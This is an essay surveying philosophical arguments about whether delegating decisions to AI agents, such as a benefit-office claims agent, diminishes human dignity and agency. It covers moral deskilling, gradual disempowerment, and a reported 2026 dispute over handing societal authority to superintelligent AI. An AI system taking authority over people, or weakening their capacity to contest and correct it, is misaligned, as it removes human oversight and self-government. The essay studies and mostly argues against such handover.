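The benefit agent also affects the people who used to do its work. Before the office installed it, a caseworker judged each claim and had to defend her judgement on appeal, but now she watches a queue. Several writers think she has lost part of her dignity, even though nobody has humiliated her and she may be glad of the rest.

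Writers who hold this view start from the idea that people live out their dignity partly by deciding, acting and answering for what they did. Someone who hands over most of her decisions keeps her dignity as a status, but she makes less and less use of the capacity for self-government on which Kant based it. The writers disagree about whether people lose the habit of acting, the skill of judging, independence, the sense of being needed, or power over institutions.

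### Danaher's crisis of moral patiency

The philosopher John Danaher makes the broadest version of this argument in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*. A moral patient, such as a newborn baby, is a being that others can wrong or benefit, but that doesn't set and pursue moral goals of its own. Healthy adults are both moral patients and moral agents, and philosophers usually treat these as fixed statuses. Danaher accepts that AI won't take anyone's status away. But he compares moral agency to a muscle that wastes without exercise, and he expects AI to reduce both the need and the desire to exercise it. He illustrates the result with the film *Wall-E*, in which well-meaning robots feed, carry and entertain the passengers of a spaceship who no longer do anything for themselves.

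Danaher thinks this would threaten more than the passengers' characters. In Greek virtue ethics, a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty, which requires acting. Liberal states limit coercion because they presume that citizens can direct their own lives. The campaigns against slavery and for women's equality were largely struggles to have enslaved people and women recognised as agents.

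Losing one area of activity would not be a crisis. A person who stops driving because the car drives itself can put the effort into something else, and may be better off. Danaher's argument therefore depends on machines taking over all the main areas of adult agency at about the same time. He points to three trends: machines replace workers, algorithms take over official decisions, and digital assistants choose people's partners and exercise routines and motivate them to follow through.

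In Danaher's example of the second trend, an algorithm advises an official to deny someone welfare on suspicion of fraud. The official doesn't understand the basis for the advice and isn't inclined, or able, to question it. She acts in a minimal sense by clicking the button, but Danaher calls her little more than a "rubber stamp" because she is not using her own moral understanding.

In *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, Berman Chan (2020) replies that Danaher has shown a temptation but not that most people will give in to it. Chan cites Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experiences they wanted for the rest of their lives. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to live their own lives and be a certain sort of person. They might refuse an all-purpose assistant for the same reason.

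Chan is right that Danaher needs to provide some evidence here, but the comparison with Nozick's machine is not very reassuring. The machine involves one enormous choice with the terms spelled out, whereas people take up assistants one convenient task at a time and may never consider what they are giving up overall. Chan's reply also applies only to private life. The caseworker did not give in to temptation, because her manager installed the agent. Danaher's argument is therefore stronger for workplaces than for homes. He hopes his warning will help prevent what it predicts, and he has also made a more optimistic case for automation.

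### Judgement without practice

Danaher is mainly concerned with whether people act, while the philosopher Shannon Vallor asks whether they will still know how to act well. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues, like skills, through repetition. A child becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first following an honest person's example, and eventually learns whom to tell, when and how. Knowing how to be fair doesn't guarantee that someone will be fair, but nobody can be reliably fair without that knowledge.

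Soldiers learn restraint by deciding when to use force and when to hold back. If autonomous weapons make those decisions, soldiers lose the practice. Vallor calls the result "moral deskilling", borrowing "deskilling" from sociologists, who used it to describe machinists' loss of skill when factory tools were automated.

Keeping a person in charge of the machine doesn't solve the problem. Vallor argues that a supervisor can overrule decisions competently only after making many similar ones and learning from the mistakes. She doubts that simulators could replace this experience, because nothing in them carries the same moral weight. The caseworker who hears the applicant's appeal this year may have decided hundreds of claims before the agent was introduced, but her successor in ten years may have decided none. Charles Ess, who writes on media ethics, fears that in the extreme case people wouldn't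 miss their autonomy, because they would have forgotten, or "never learned in the first place", what it meant to pursue it.

Vallor also thinks the loss would be regrettable even if the machines decided better. She compares it to losing handicraft, since it would be sad if nobody could make beautiful things any more, however good the factory versions were. Her claim is doubtful for some military skills. If wars ended, soldiers would lose the skill of holding their fire under pressure, and few people would regret that loss. The claim is more persuasive for skills people need in all parts of life. A caseworker who has learned to notice when a rule fits somebody badly can also use that skill on a jury or with her own children.

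Some deskilling is harmless or even good. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making and Moral Deskilling*, Brian Patrick Green observes that few people in rich countries could now run a subsistence farm, which has freed them to do other things. He suggests learning from airlines, where pilots use the autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight and handle take-offs and landings, which demand the most skill, themselves. The benefit office could likewise let the agent handle the obvious approvals and leave disputed claims to caseworkers, although new staff usually learn on the easy cases.

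Vallor would confine automation in war to decisions that people make intolerably badly. For other decisions, she suggests that AI could point out morally important facts and give soldiers feedback on their habits. An agent that told the caseworker about the missing hospital report and left the decision to her would follow this approach. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, accepts that technology could improve people's moral skills but thinks that market and cultural forces don't currently favour this. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that delegation frees judgement for harder matters, and that people who pay attention to how their capacities are changing may exchange technical skills for humanistic ones.

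People also have to think their judgement worth exercising. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman" because it reduces being human to solving problems quickly and accurately. Her objection applies even to capable machines, so their recent progress doesn't refute it. But the theory of moral deskilling still needs better evidence. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on it is mostly conceptual and narrative.

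### Enslaved masters

In an essay for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, where he directs technology ethics, Green argues that AI could turn people into "enslaved masters". The idea comes from a passage in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people fight because each wants the other's recognition, and one submits out of fear of death. The winner becomes a master, but the servant's recognition is worth little to him because he doesn't regard the servant as an equal. The master only consumes what the servant makes, while the servant discovers his own abilities in the things he makes.

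Green emphasises the practical side of this story, as Hegel's interpreter Alexandre Kojève did. The master can achieve nothing without the slave, so he is in a sense the slave's captive. People who rely on AI for everything would likewise choose goals but have no means of their own to reach them. Green adds that even the goals may not remain their own, since recommendations and nudges can shape what people want.

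Mark Coeckelbergh (2015) makes a similar argument in "The tragedy of the master", where the danger is that people remain masters and become vulnerable and alienated as a result. He defines work as mixing one's labour with nature, so he doesn't count supervising a machine as work, though repairing it would count. But by this definition the caseworker wasn't working when she read files by hand, so the definition can't explain what she lost when the agent took them over.

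The comparison with Hegel also fails at an important point. Hegel's servant gains what the master loses, whereas nobody has shown that an AI agent comes to understand itself by processing applications. The people who control the agent gain instead. Once the benefit office has dismissed its caseworkers, the supplier can raise its prices or change how the agent weighs evidence, and the office will find it hard to refuse. Coeckelbergh himself questions whether people should think of machines as slaves at all, but he believes the discussion draws attention to power among human beings. The argument is more convincing when read as being about that power.

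### Convivial tools

Control over technology is also a central concern of Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Illich called a tool "convivial" if it extends what people can do and leaves them in control of it. Industrial tools, by contrast, make people dependent and can acquire a "radical monopoly". He considered the telephone convivial because callers can say what they like to whomever they choose. Cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because the city had been built around driving to the point that people could barely get around on foot.

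O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply this distinction to AI. They think AI can be convivial as a tool but not in an agentic form that reduces people's autonomy. They would therefore prioritise "tool AI", meaning specialised systems that people use on specific problems, over systems that make decisions for people. One model is the "scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed, which would explain the world without acting on it.

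Illich's distinction doesn't match the one between tools and agents, though. A car is a tool whose driver chooses every turn, but Illich thought cars could make a whole city dependent. The office's spreadsheet gave the applicant no more control over her case than the agent does. Conversely, an agent that ordinary people could direct, inspect and easily do without might be convivial. Illich's ideas support a general preference for tool AI less clearly than they support keeping caseworkers who can decide claims without the agent.

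### Being needed

Many people exercise their agency mainly at work, where they provide for their families, develop virtues and do things that others need. Danaher thinks a universal basic income would replace their wages but not this exercise of agency. He calls such an income "in some ways, an agency-denying solution", because people would receive money without producing anything of value in return. O'Neill and colleagues quote John Maynard Keynes's 1930 warning that once people had solved the problem of scarcity, they would be "deprived of their traditional purpose". They add that even those who still have jobs may come to feel socially useless.

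O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations to see which are at risk from automation. The jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying and meaningful on estimates from 2013, but that relationship weakened or even reversed on estimates from 2023, when the exposed occupations included teachers, therapists and senior executives. Exposed jobs will not necessarily be replaced, but automation can no longer be expected to remove only drudgery.

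The argument needs care when applied to benefit claims. Danaher does not say that living on a payment makes someone less of an agent. If it did, granting the woman's application would diminish her. He notes that some disabilities leave agency intact, and he accepts that having to earn a living can suppress it. The benefit might give her more control over her good days than a job would. She might spend them looking after a neighbour's children, and the neighbour would need her even though nobody paid her.

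O'Neill and colleagues similarly point to retired people, who often find purpose in care, learning and civic life. For people of working age, they prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, and would use the gains from AI to pay for work such as environmental restoration and mental health support. But they also list therapists among the occupations exposed to AI. If machines could do this work as well as people, the workers would be needed only because a government had reserved it for them, and they would probably know it. The proposal is more promising for jobs that people want a human to do.

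### Gradual disempowerment

Being needed also gives people power. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, centres on this idea. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them respond. This can happen without any machine rebelling or any official intending it.

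*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the process could work inside an institution. Managers come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and route decisions around it. Each time, the institution becomes less able to exercise judgement. Eventually nobody has the expertise or standing to contest the machines' decisions, and people have lost power even though they still have their votes.

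The applicant's position seems to count against Kulveit's theory. The state doesn't depend on her labour, yet it provides a benefit for people like her, which voters support out of sympathy or because they might fall ill themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that this sympathy is effective only because governments still need the people who feel it. If governments stopped needing the healthy majority too, the applicant would lose her protectors. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test before that protection is lost.

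According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), delegations that are each reasonable can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. Even so, not every delegation is a step towards disempowerment. People can keep meaningful agency without supervising every action, but they need a practical ability to shape important goals, contest decisions and change the arrangements. The benefit agent might pass this test if applicants had a real appeal and the office could go back to using caseworkers, which would be hard if it had dismissed them all.

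The leaders of AI companies also say they want people to stay in charge. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, sees him as distinguishing whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work. These are hard to separate in a benefit office, where the work of processing applications is also a way of governing the applicants.

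### What the Declaration and the Council ask for

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for "trustworthy and controllable" AI tools that increase what people can do and empower users "rather than enfeeble" them. It demands off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also calls for a "right to grow" for children and opposes developments that irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future.

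The signatories want humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", so they don't oppose delegation as such. But this leaves open which humans should choose. In the benefit office the manager chose, and neither the caseworker nor the applicant had a say. The demand for choice can also conflict with the demand to avoid enfeeblement, because people may freely choose an assistant that enfeebles them.

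The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, set up a nineteen-member Council on AI Ethics in February 2026. The council's founding document, The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), is more a call for inquiry than a list of rules. The council thinks most ethics committees go straight to what we should do about AI, but people first need a better grasp of "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" It doesn't expect everyone to give the same answer. This suits the subject of dignity, whose source Kantians and Catholics disagree about, but a manager who has to decide this month whether to buy an AI agent will need more definite guidance.

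### Doctors, lawyers and servants

One objection is that people have always delegated decisions. They let doctors choose their medicines and lawyers run their cases, and the rich let servants run nearly everything else. In P. G. Wodehouse's stories, Bertie Wooster relies on his valet, Jeeves, to choose his clothes, arrange his travel and get him out of engagements to marry. Readers laugh at Bertie, but they don't think he has less dignity than other people.

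Green answers that when one person delegates to another, someone still knows how to do the job and can explain it, whereas with AI perhaps nobody does. This is a good reason for a society to worry, but it makes little difference to the person delegating. A patient having her appendix removed depends as completely on a human surgeon as she would on a machine.

Automation has usually opened up new and richer fields for human expertise, as when office workers stopped copying documents and took on more demanding tasks. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor argues that economic and political conditions may stop that from happening this time, because machine expertise, or something that looks like it, will be a cheap substitute in the new fields too. Whether she is right depends partly on which jobs employers and governments decide to keep for people.

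### A status that idleness cannot damage

A second objection is that if nobody can lose dignity as a status, a life of complete idleness can't damage it, and an idle man has as much of it as the valet who manages his life.

The objection is correct about status, but people can fail to live up to a status they still have, as a judge does by sleeping through a trial. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that people's dignity gives them duties to themselves, including duties to develop their abilities and to avoid servility. He had already mocked the comforts of delegation in "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), where he described people who let a book understand things for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet, and who need not think as long as they can pay.

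The philosopher Marcus Singer objected in 1959 that duties to oneself make no sense. Someone who has a right to another person's help can release that person from the duty to give it, so anybody who owed a duty to themselves could cancel it. Kantians reply that people owe these duties to the humanity in their own person, which they have no right to waive. Green relies on a similar idea when he says we should stop someone who tries to sell themselves into slavery. But unlike people who sell themselves, people who use an assistant can usually reverse their choice, at least until they have forgotten how to manage without it.

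Even if the duty to develop one's abilities is real, it can't require the caseworker to go on deciding claims when she would rather learn the cello, because Kant left people a good deal of freedom over which abilities to develop and how far. The duty counts only against something close to wholesale delegation, so the reply from Kant also depends on a claim about how much AI can take over.

People hand medical decisions to a doctor and legal ones to a lawyer, but a single AI agent could plan a person's meals, contest her parking fine and draft an apology to her sister. In the survey for Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), 56% of the 386 experts expected AI, once significantly more advanced, to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That wording is too broad to settle whether people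 will hand over decisions this widely, since a weather forecast also influences what people do.

The philosopher Erica Neely, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), thinks people are unlikely to hand all their moral decisions to machines. She doesn't leave all her arithmetic to a calculator, and she expects that people will sometimes want to make moral decisions themselves. This is a fair reply to Danaher, whose argument depends on machines taking over nearly everything. It is weaker against Vallor, because a caseworker can lose her skill at judging claims even if she makes all her other decisions herself.

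The kind of decision people hand over may matter more than how many they hand over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, looks for users who hand over choices about relationships, careers or ethics and act on the answer without evaluating it. By this standard, someone could let an agent book every train she takes and lose nothing important. It would be different if she asked it every evening whether she had been wrong to quarrel with her sister and always accepted its answer.

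## The view that delegation can serve human dignity

Some writers think that delegating decisions to AI could make people's lives more dignified. In their view, dignity depends on whether people direct their own lives, and people can do that without taking every step themselves. If a woman let an agent book her trains so that she could spend the evening with her sister, these writers would call that a good use of her freedom. They think much larger delegations could serve dignity too, though they accept that people can delegate badly.

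### Delegating as a way of governing oneself

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either endorse them or try to change them. One of his examples is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so the Sirens cannot lure him onto the rocks, and to ignore him if he begs for release. The ropes limit what he can do, but they are part of a plan he has thought about and endorses.

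On this view, the number of decisions people make is a poor measure of their autonomy. A woman who leaves her tax return to an AI agent so that she can finish a novel may be governing her life better than a man who fills in every form himself and never gets round to what he cares about.

Joseph Raz's work on authority suggests a test for when to delegate. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person normally has good reason to accept someone else's instructions if following them helps her act on the reasons she already has better than working things out alone would. For example, a patient who wants to stay well serves her own purpose when she does what the pharmacist says, because the pharmacist knows how her drugs interact. Raz later added that this holds only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. Most people would want to choose their own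 spouse even if a program could choose better.

Raz was writing about human authorities, chiefly the law, but his test is easy to apply to AI agents. It would allow people to delegate a great deal, and more as agents improve. But it is hard to know whether an agent passes. The applicant can rely on the pharmacist's training and licence, but may have only the supplier's claims about how well a new agent performs.

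Holders of this view also deny that human worth ever depended on being the best at making decisions. If it did, surgeons would be worth more than their patients. After a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, people kept playing chess, and no one concluded that humans were worth less. This argument seems right, and it addresses one common fear about very capable machines. It doesn't address Vallor's worry about what happens to people's judgement when they stop using it, or Susienka's complaint about what officials owe the people they decide about.

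### Bad jobs and scarce help

In India, people still climb into sewers to clear them by hand, although it is illegal, and some suffocate. Genrobotics, a company in Kerala, makes a robot that goes down the manhole while a worker operates it from the street. Few people would say the worker loses dignity by staying out of the sewer. But the worker still directs the robot, so it is a tool, and we can learn little about agents from this example.

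Content moderation is a closer case because the work consists of decisions. Moderators watch videos of torture and child abuse to decide which ones a website should remove, and an AI system could spare them much of that. But AI developers have also created similar work. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a system to filter such text. Anyone who defends AI because it ends degrading work also has to count the degrading work involved in building it.

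The disability movement gives this view some of its best support. In *What is Independent Living*, Ratzka (2003) explains that disabled people in the movement who call for independence are demanding the same choices and control in everyday life that other people have. They do not mean doing everything by themselves or needing nobody. By this definition, a man who needs help to wash, dress and eat is independent if he chooses his helpers and tells them what to do. He is more independent than someone who needs help only with shopping but has a care company decide when he shops.

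Ratzka was writing long before AI agents, but his definition fits them well. On a bad day, the applicant could have an agent order her groceries, move a hospital appointment and check whether the station lift is working. Delegating these tasks would not make her any less independent in Ratzka's sense. The benefit office's agent may run on the same model, but it does nothing for her independence because she doesn't direct it. She also needs physical help that software can't give, such as getting down the stairs. If the authorities gave her an agent in place of a human assistant, she would have less control over her day, however good the agent was.

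Agents could also bring expert help to people who have never been able to pay for it. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. An applicant without a lawyer could ask an agent for help with her refusal letter. The agent could read the letter, find that the office never received the hospital report, request the report and draft an appeal. If the office had used a well-calibrated agent of the kind Huq wants, she might not have needed to appeal.

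Waldron describes modern dignity as a nobleman's rank extended to everybody. If this is right, delegation is relevant to dignity because one privilege of that rank was having competent people to act on one's behalf, which most of us have never had.

The rich will probably keep their human lawyers while other people use software. That is hardly a reason to withhold the software from someone who would otherwise have no help. But the inequality becomes a serious worry if a government closes the legal aid office because cheap AI agents are available, since people who can't afford a lawyer would then have nobody to sit beside them at a hearing.

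### Whether a good life requires being needed

Danaher, who warned that AI could turn people into passive moral patients, also strongly supports automating work. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that we should hasten its end. Fanning's (2019) review of the book, *What are we going to do?*, explains that Danaher accepts that jobs offer mastery, community and status as well as an income, but thinks that weaker unions, electronic surveillance and widening inequality are eliminating many of these advantages. Fanning thinks Danaher makes too much of a Gallup poll in which only 15% of workers worldwide were "engaged" by their work, because such surveys force people to give a single answer to a very complicated question.

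Danaher is much less enthusiastic about automating the rest of life. He argues that it can block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention, undermine their autonomy through manipulation, and leave them as passive recipients of well-being. One remedy he considers is a "Cyborg Utopia", in which people merge with technology to keep up with it, but he thinks this could bring serious practical and ethical risks. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people stop trying to stay relevant in the "real" world and turn to worlds that technology sustains, above all games.

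He admits that this looks at first like giving up, but replies that much of what we call reality is already virtual. A football league, for instance, exists only because people accept its rules, yet players can show real skill and courage. This is a decent answer to the charge that people without work would be passive. It is a weaker answer to the concern about losing control, because somebody or something else would be running the systems that keep the players fed.

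*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) starts from a more extreme possibility, a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom distinguishes two problems. The first, "shallow redundancy", is the loss of jobs, which Bostrom thinks people could overcome by developing a culture of leisure, with an education that prepares them for the arts, sport, nature and conversation. The second, "deep redundancy", is worse because it makes even self-improvement pointless, since tiny machines could exercise people's muscles while they slept and AI could write new skills directly into their brains.

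Bostrom is optimistic even about deep redundancy. He expects redundant people to have lives full of pleasure and beauty, and he thinks AI could keep them active by designing challenges for them, which he calls "artificial purpose". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, and redundant people could not meet that condition. Bostrom answers that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and asks why that isn't enough. Hammerton mainly criticizes Bostrom for never working out how to weigh pleasure and beauty against a lack of meaning, so readers can't tell whether the exchange would be worth it.

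For an argument about dignity, though, Bostrom doesn't have to show that this would be the best kind of life. Kant held that usefulness gives something a price, not dignity, and a woman with advanced dementia has full dignity even though nobody needs her to do anything. People also want one another for reasons other than usefulness. The sister who expects a visit this evening wants that particular person to come, even if someone else would be more capable.

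Neither book removes the worry about gradual disempowerment, that institutions may stop responding to people they no longer need. People who aren't needed may still live well, but only for as long as whoever is in charge allows it.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever put AI in charge. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than any person) rather than fight to keep it.

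According to Mills, proponents of this view reason that if AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, insisting on human control is irrational and may even be morally wrong. They say, for example, that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

She also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In February he told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, much as Raz's test allows. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often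 advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future" and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, saying that keeping people in control was a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

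Amodei rejected the Axios account on the day it appeared. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports him saying that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Castro writes that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. He opposes letting AI govern society but not letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called this kind of delegation "clearly desirable in many cases", though he would slow or stop some of it to limit job losses or to keep AI from building more powerful AI without enough supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products.

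The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover to AI from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the denial consistent with what Amodei has said in public for years. He objects that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and the only acceptable alternative he knows of is not to build it.

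Amodei's distinction is useful, but the word "task" doesn't show where to draw it. A driverless car has no authority over the passenger who chose the destination, whereas a system that distributes incomes has authority over the people who live on them, even if its makers call distribution a single task. The difference is whether the result binds people who never agreed to the arrangement. By that standard, the economy in the 2024 essay would be a form of government by AI. Amodei could consistently describe that economy as a possibility and oppose it, but he would need to state his opposition.

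Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take over running society a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he thinks people share this expectation because they see the takeover as inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. Ball works for one of Anthropic's competitors, though he says in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that the views are his own. If he is right, many people who expect the takeover can't use the argument from autonomy to defend it, because that argument depends on people choosing to delegate, and these people think they can't prevent it.

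### Mill on selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to run their own lives, even badly, but he made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. The principle of freedom, he wrote, cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". He reasoned that we let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

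Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery depends on the choice being permanent, so it doesn't apply to a traveller who lets an agent book her trains and can book her own next week. Mill also agreed with Wilhelm von Humboldt that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and he thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from nearly all agreements except those about money. He would probably have accepted Odysseus's decision to be tied to the mast, because the crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens.

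The argument does apply to some proposals for superintelligence. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values they intended. Even if such a system would give control back when asked, as a defender could argue, people would be relying on its continued goodwill. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

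Some philosophers reject Mill's exception. Robert Nozick thought that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery. But in the same passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for someone else. So even on his more permissive view, a person who wanted an AI to rule her could not consent on her neighbour's behalf.

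### Consent for a whole society

Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play in a handover. The people closest to the decision work for a few companies, and one of these people told her he didn't prefer a handover but could see no other option once superintelligence arrives.

A majority vote may not be enough to authorise a country to hand its government over to AI permanently, even though governments bind people who voted against them all the time. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because it holds that power only by delegation from the people. A referendum would avoid this objection, but it would still bind people who hadn't been born yet. The losers of an ordinary election and their children get another chance to win, and a permanent handover would take that chance away.

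Making better decisions would not give a machine the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund imagines saying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat and still have no right to control his diet. People who hold that worth doesn't depend on being the best decision-maker have reason to accept this limit. If superior judgement doesn't make a being worth more than others, it is hard to see why it alone should give that being authority over them.

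Consent to delegation can also weaken without any vote. If most applicants use agents, the benefit office may come to expect long, perfectly organised appeals, and someone who writes her own on two sheets of paper will look unprepared. Although everyone else chose freely, their choices will have made it much harder for her to do without an agent.

### Who owns the agent

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?*, asks who will own the agents and their output when billions of them do the work. The question matters just as much for a single assistant. Fanning describes Danaher's concern that technology companies keep people under constant surveillance and nudge their behaviour in ways that suit the companies. An assistant that earned its supplier a commission from a claims firm might steer the applicant towards that firm, and this would seem to her like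 helpful advice. If the same supplier had also sold the benefit office its agent, her assistant would be arguing against one of the supplier's best customers.

She needs some assurance that the AI assistant acts for her, and a practical way to leave it, but she doesn't need to own it, just as she doesn't need to own her lawyer. The disability movement worked on a similar problem with human helpers. Since 1994, Swedish law has given many disabled people money to hire personal assistants they choose, so an assistant who ignores their wishes can lose the job. If the applicant paid for her AI assistant, or controlled the public money that paid for it, its supplier would have a similar reason to serve her, which it would lack if an insurer or advertiser provided the assistant for free.

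### When the case holds

If delegating is valuable because it is a person's own choice, she has to know roughly what she is choosing. She should know what the agent may do without asking, how often it gets those things wrong and who else profits from its advice, though she needn't understand neural networks. An informed choice is harder to define for someone who has never managed without an agent. Nonalgorithmic's *Can AI amplify the human life we want to protect?* (2026) quotes Owen Yingling, a philosophy student, who explains his parents' enthusiasm for AI by saying that they "have already become the person that they are", which his own generation hasn't had the chance to do.

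The delegation should also have limits, because of Danaher's concession about automating life outside work and Raz's exception for choices that people should make themselves. The critic Becca Rothfeld, whose report in *The New Yorker* the same essay discusses, warns that if AI frees people's time only for using more AI, the result is "a kind of Ponzi scheme". The defence of delegation assumes that the person would rather be doing something else, such as seeing her sister.

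The requirement that people can take the decision back comes from Mill. This takes usable alternatives as well as an off-switch. If the applicant's assistant holds the only copy of her medical correspondence, or if the last lawyer in town who took benefit cases has retired, she can switch the assistant off and still be unable to manage without it. Keeping alternatives usable usually means that somebody must go on paying for them while few people use them. A benefit office that wanted to keep this option would have to employ caseworkers who still decide some claims, and let applicants ask for a caseworker without waiting an extra six months.

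An assistant that the applicant chose, understood and could replace would meet these conditions, and she would seem to lose no dignity by using it. But even if the manager had full information, set strict limits and kept caseworkers ready to take over when delegating to the office's agent, the applicant has delegated nothing to it, so her autonomy can't justify its power over her. Only the law that set up the office and her chance to contest the agent's decisions could justify that power.

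## Whether giving AI agents standing would lower the standing of people

If the benefit office shut down its agent and ran a newer version instead, hardly anyone would think the office had wronged the agent. That makes sense if the agent is only a tool. But if it decides how to do its task and acts with the office's authority, as a delegate does, people might owe it something too. Some lawmakers and religious thinkers fear that accepting this would diminish human dignity, because dignity would no longer set people apart.

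### Three kinds of standing

Arguments about "AI personhood" often run together legal personhood, legal duties and moral status, although these can come apart.

Legal personhood lets something hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a right to own property or a duty to pay its debts. Companies have it, and so does the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has guardians who speak for it. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the dominant theory among lawyers, that almost anything can be a legal person if the law gives it rights or duties.

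The law could also impose duties on an AI agent without making it a full legal person. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars proposed this in 2025 as "law-following AI", and *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) discusses it among the alternatives to personhood. Developers would build capable agents to refuse illegal orders. If the benefit manager told the agent to reject every tenth applicant to save money, it would have to refuse, which would protect applicants without giving the agent any rights. But the agent owns nothing and would not be deterred by punishment, so its compliance would depend on how well developers built it and on the penalties they faced for building it badly.

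Something has moral status if people can wrong it. Legislatures can ignore moral status but can't remove it. Enslaved people, for example, had moral status even when the law counted them as property.

### What people might owe to a machine like them

One of the best-known arguments that an AI could have moral status doesn't depend on any theory of what gives people theirs. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, put it roughly like this:

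1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. Some possible AIs differ from human beings in no relevant respect.
3. Those AIs would therefore deserve about as much consideration as human beings do.

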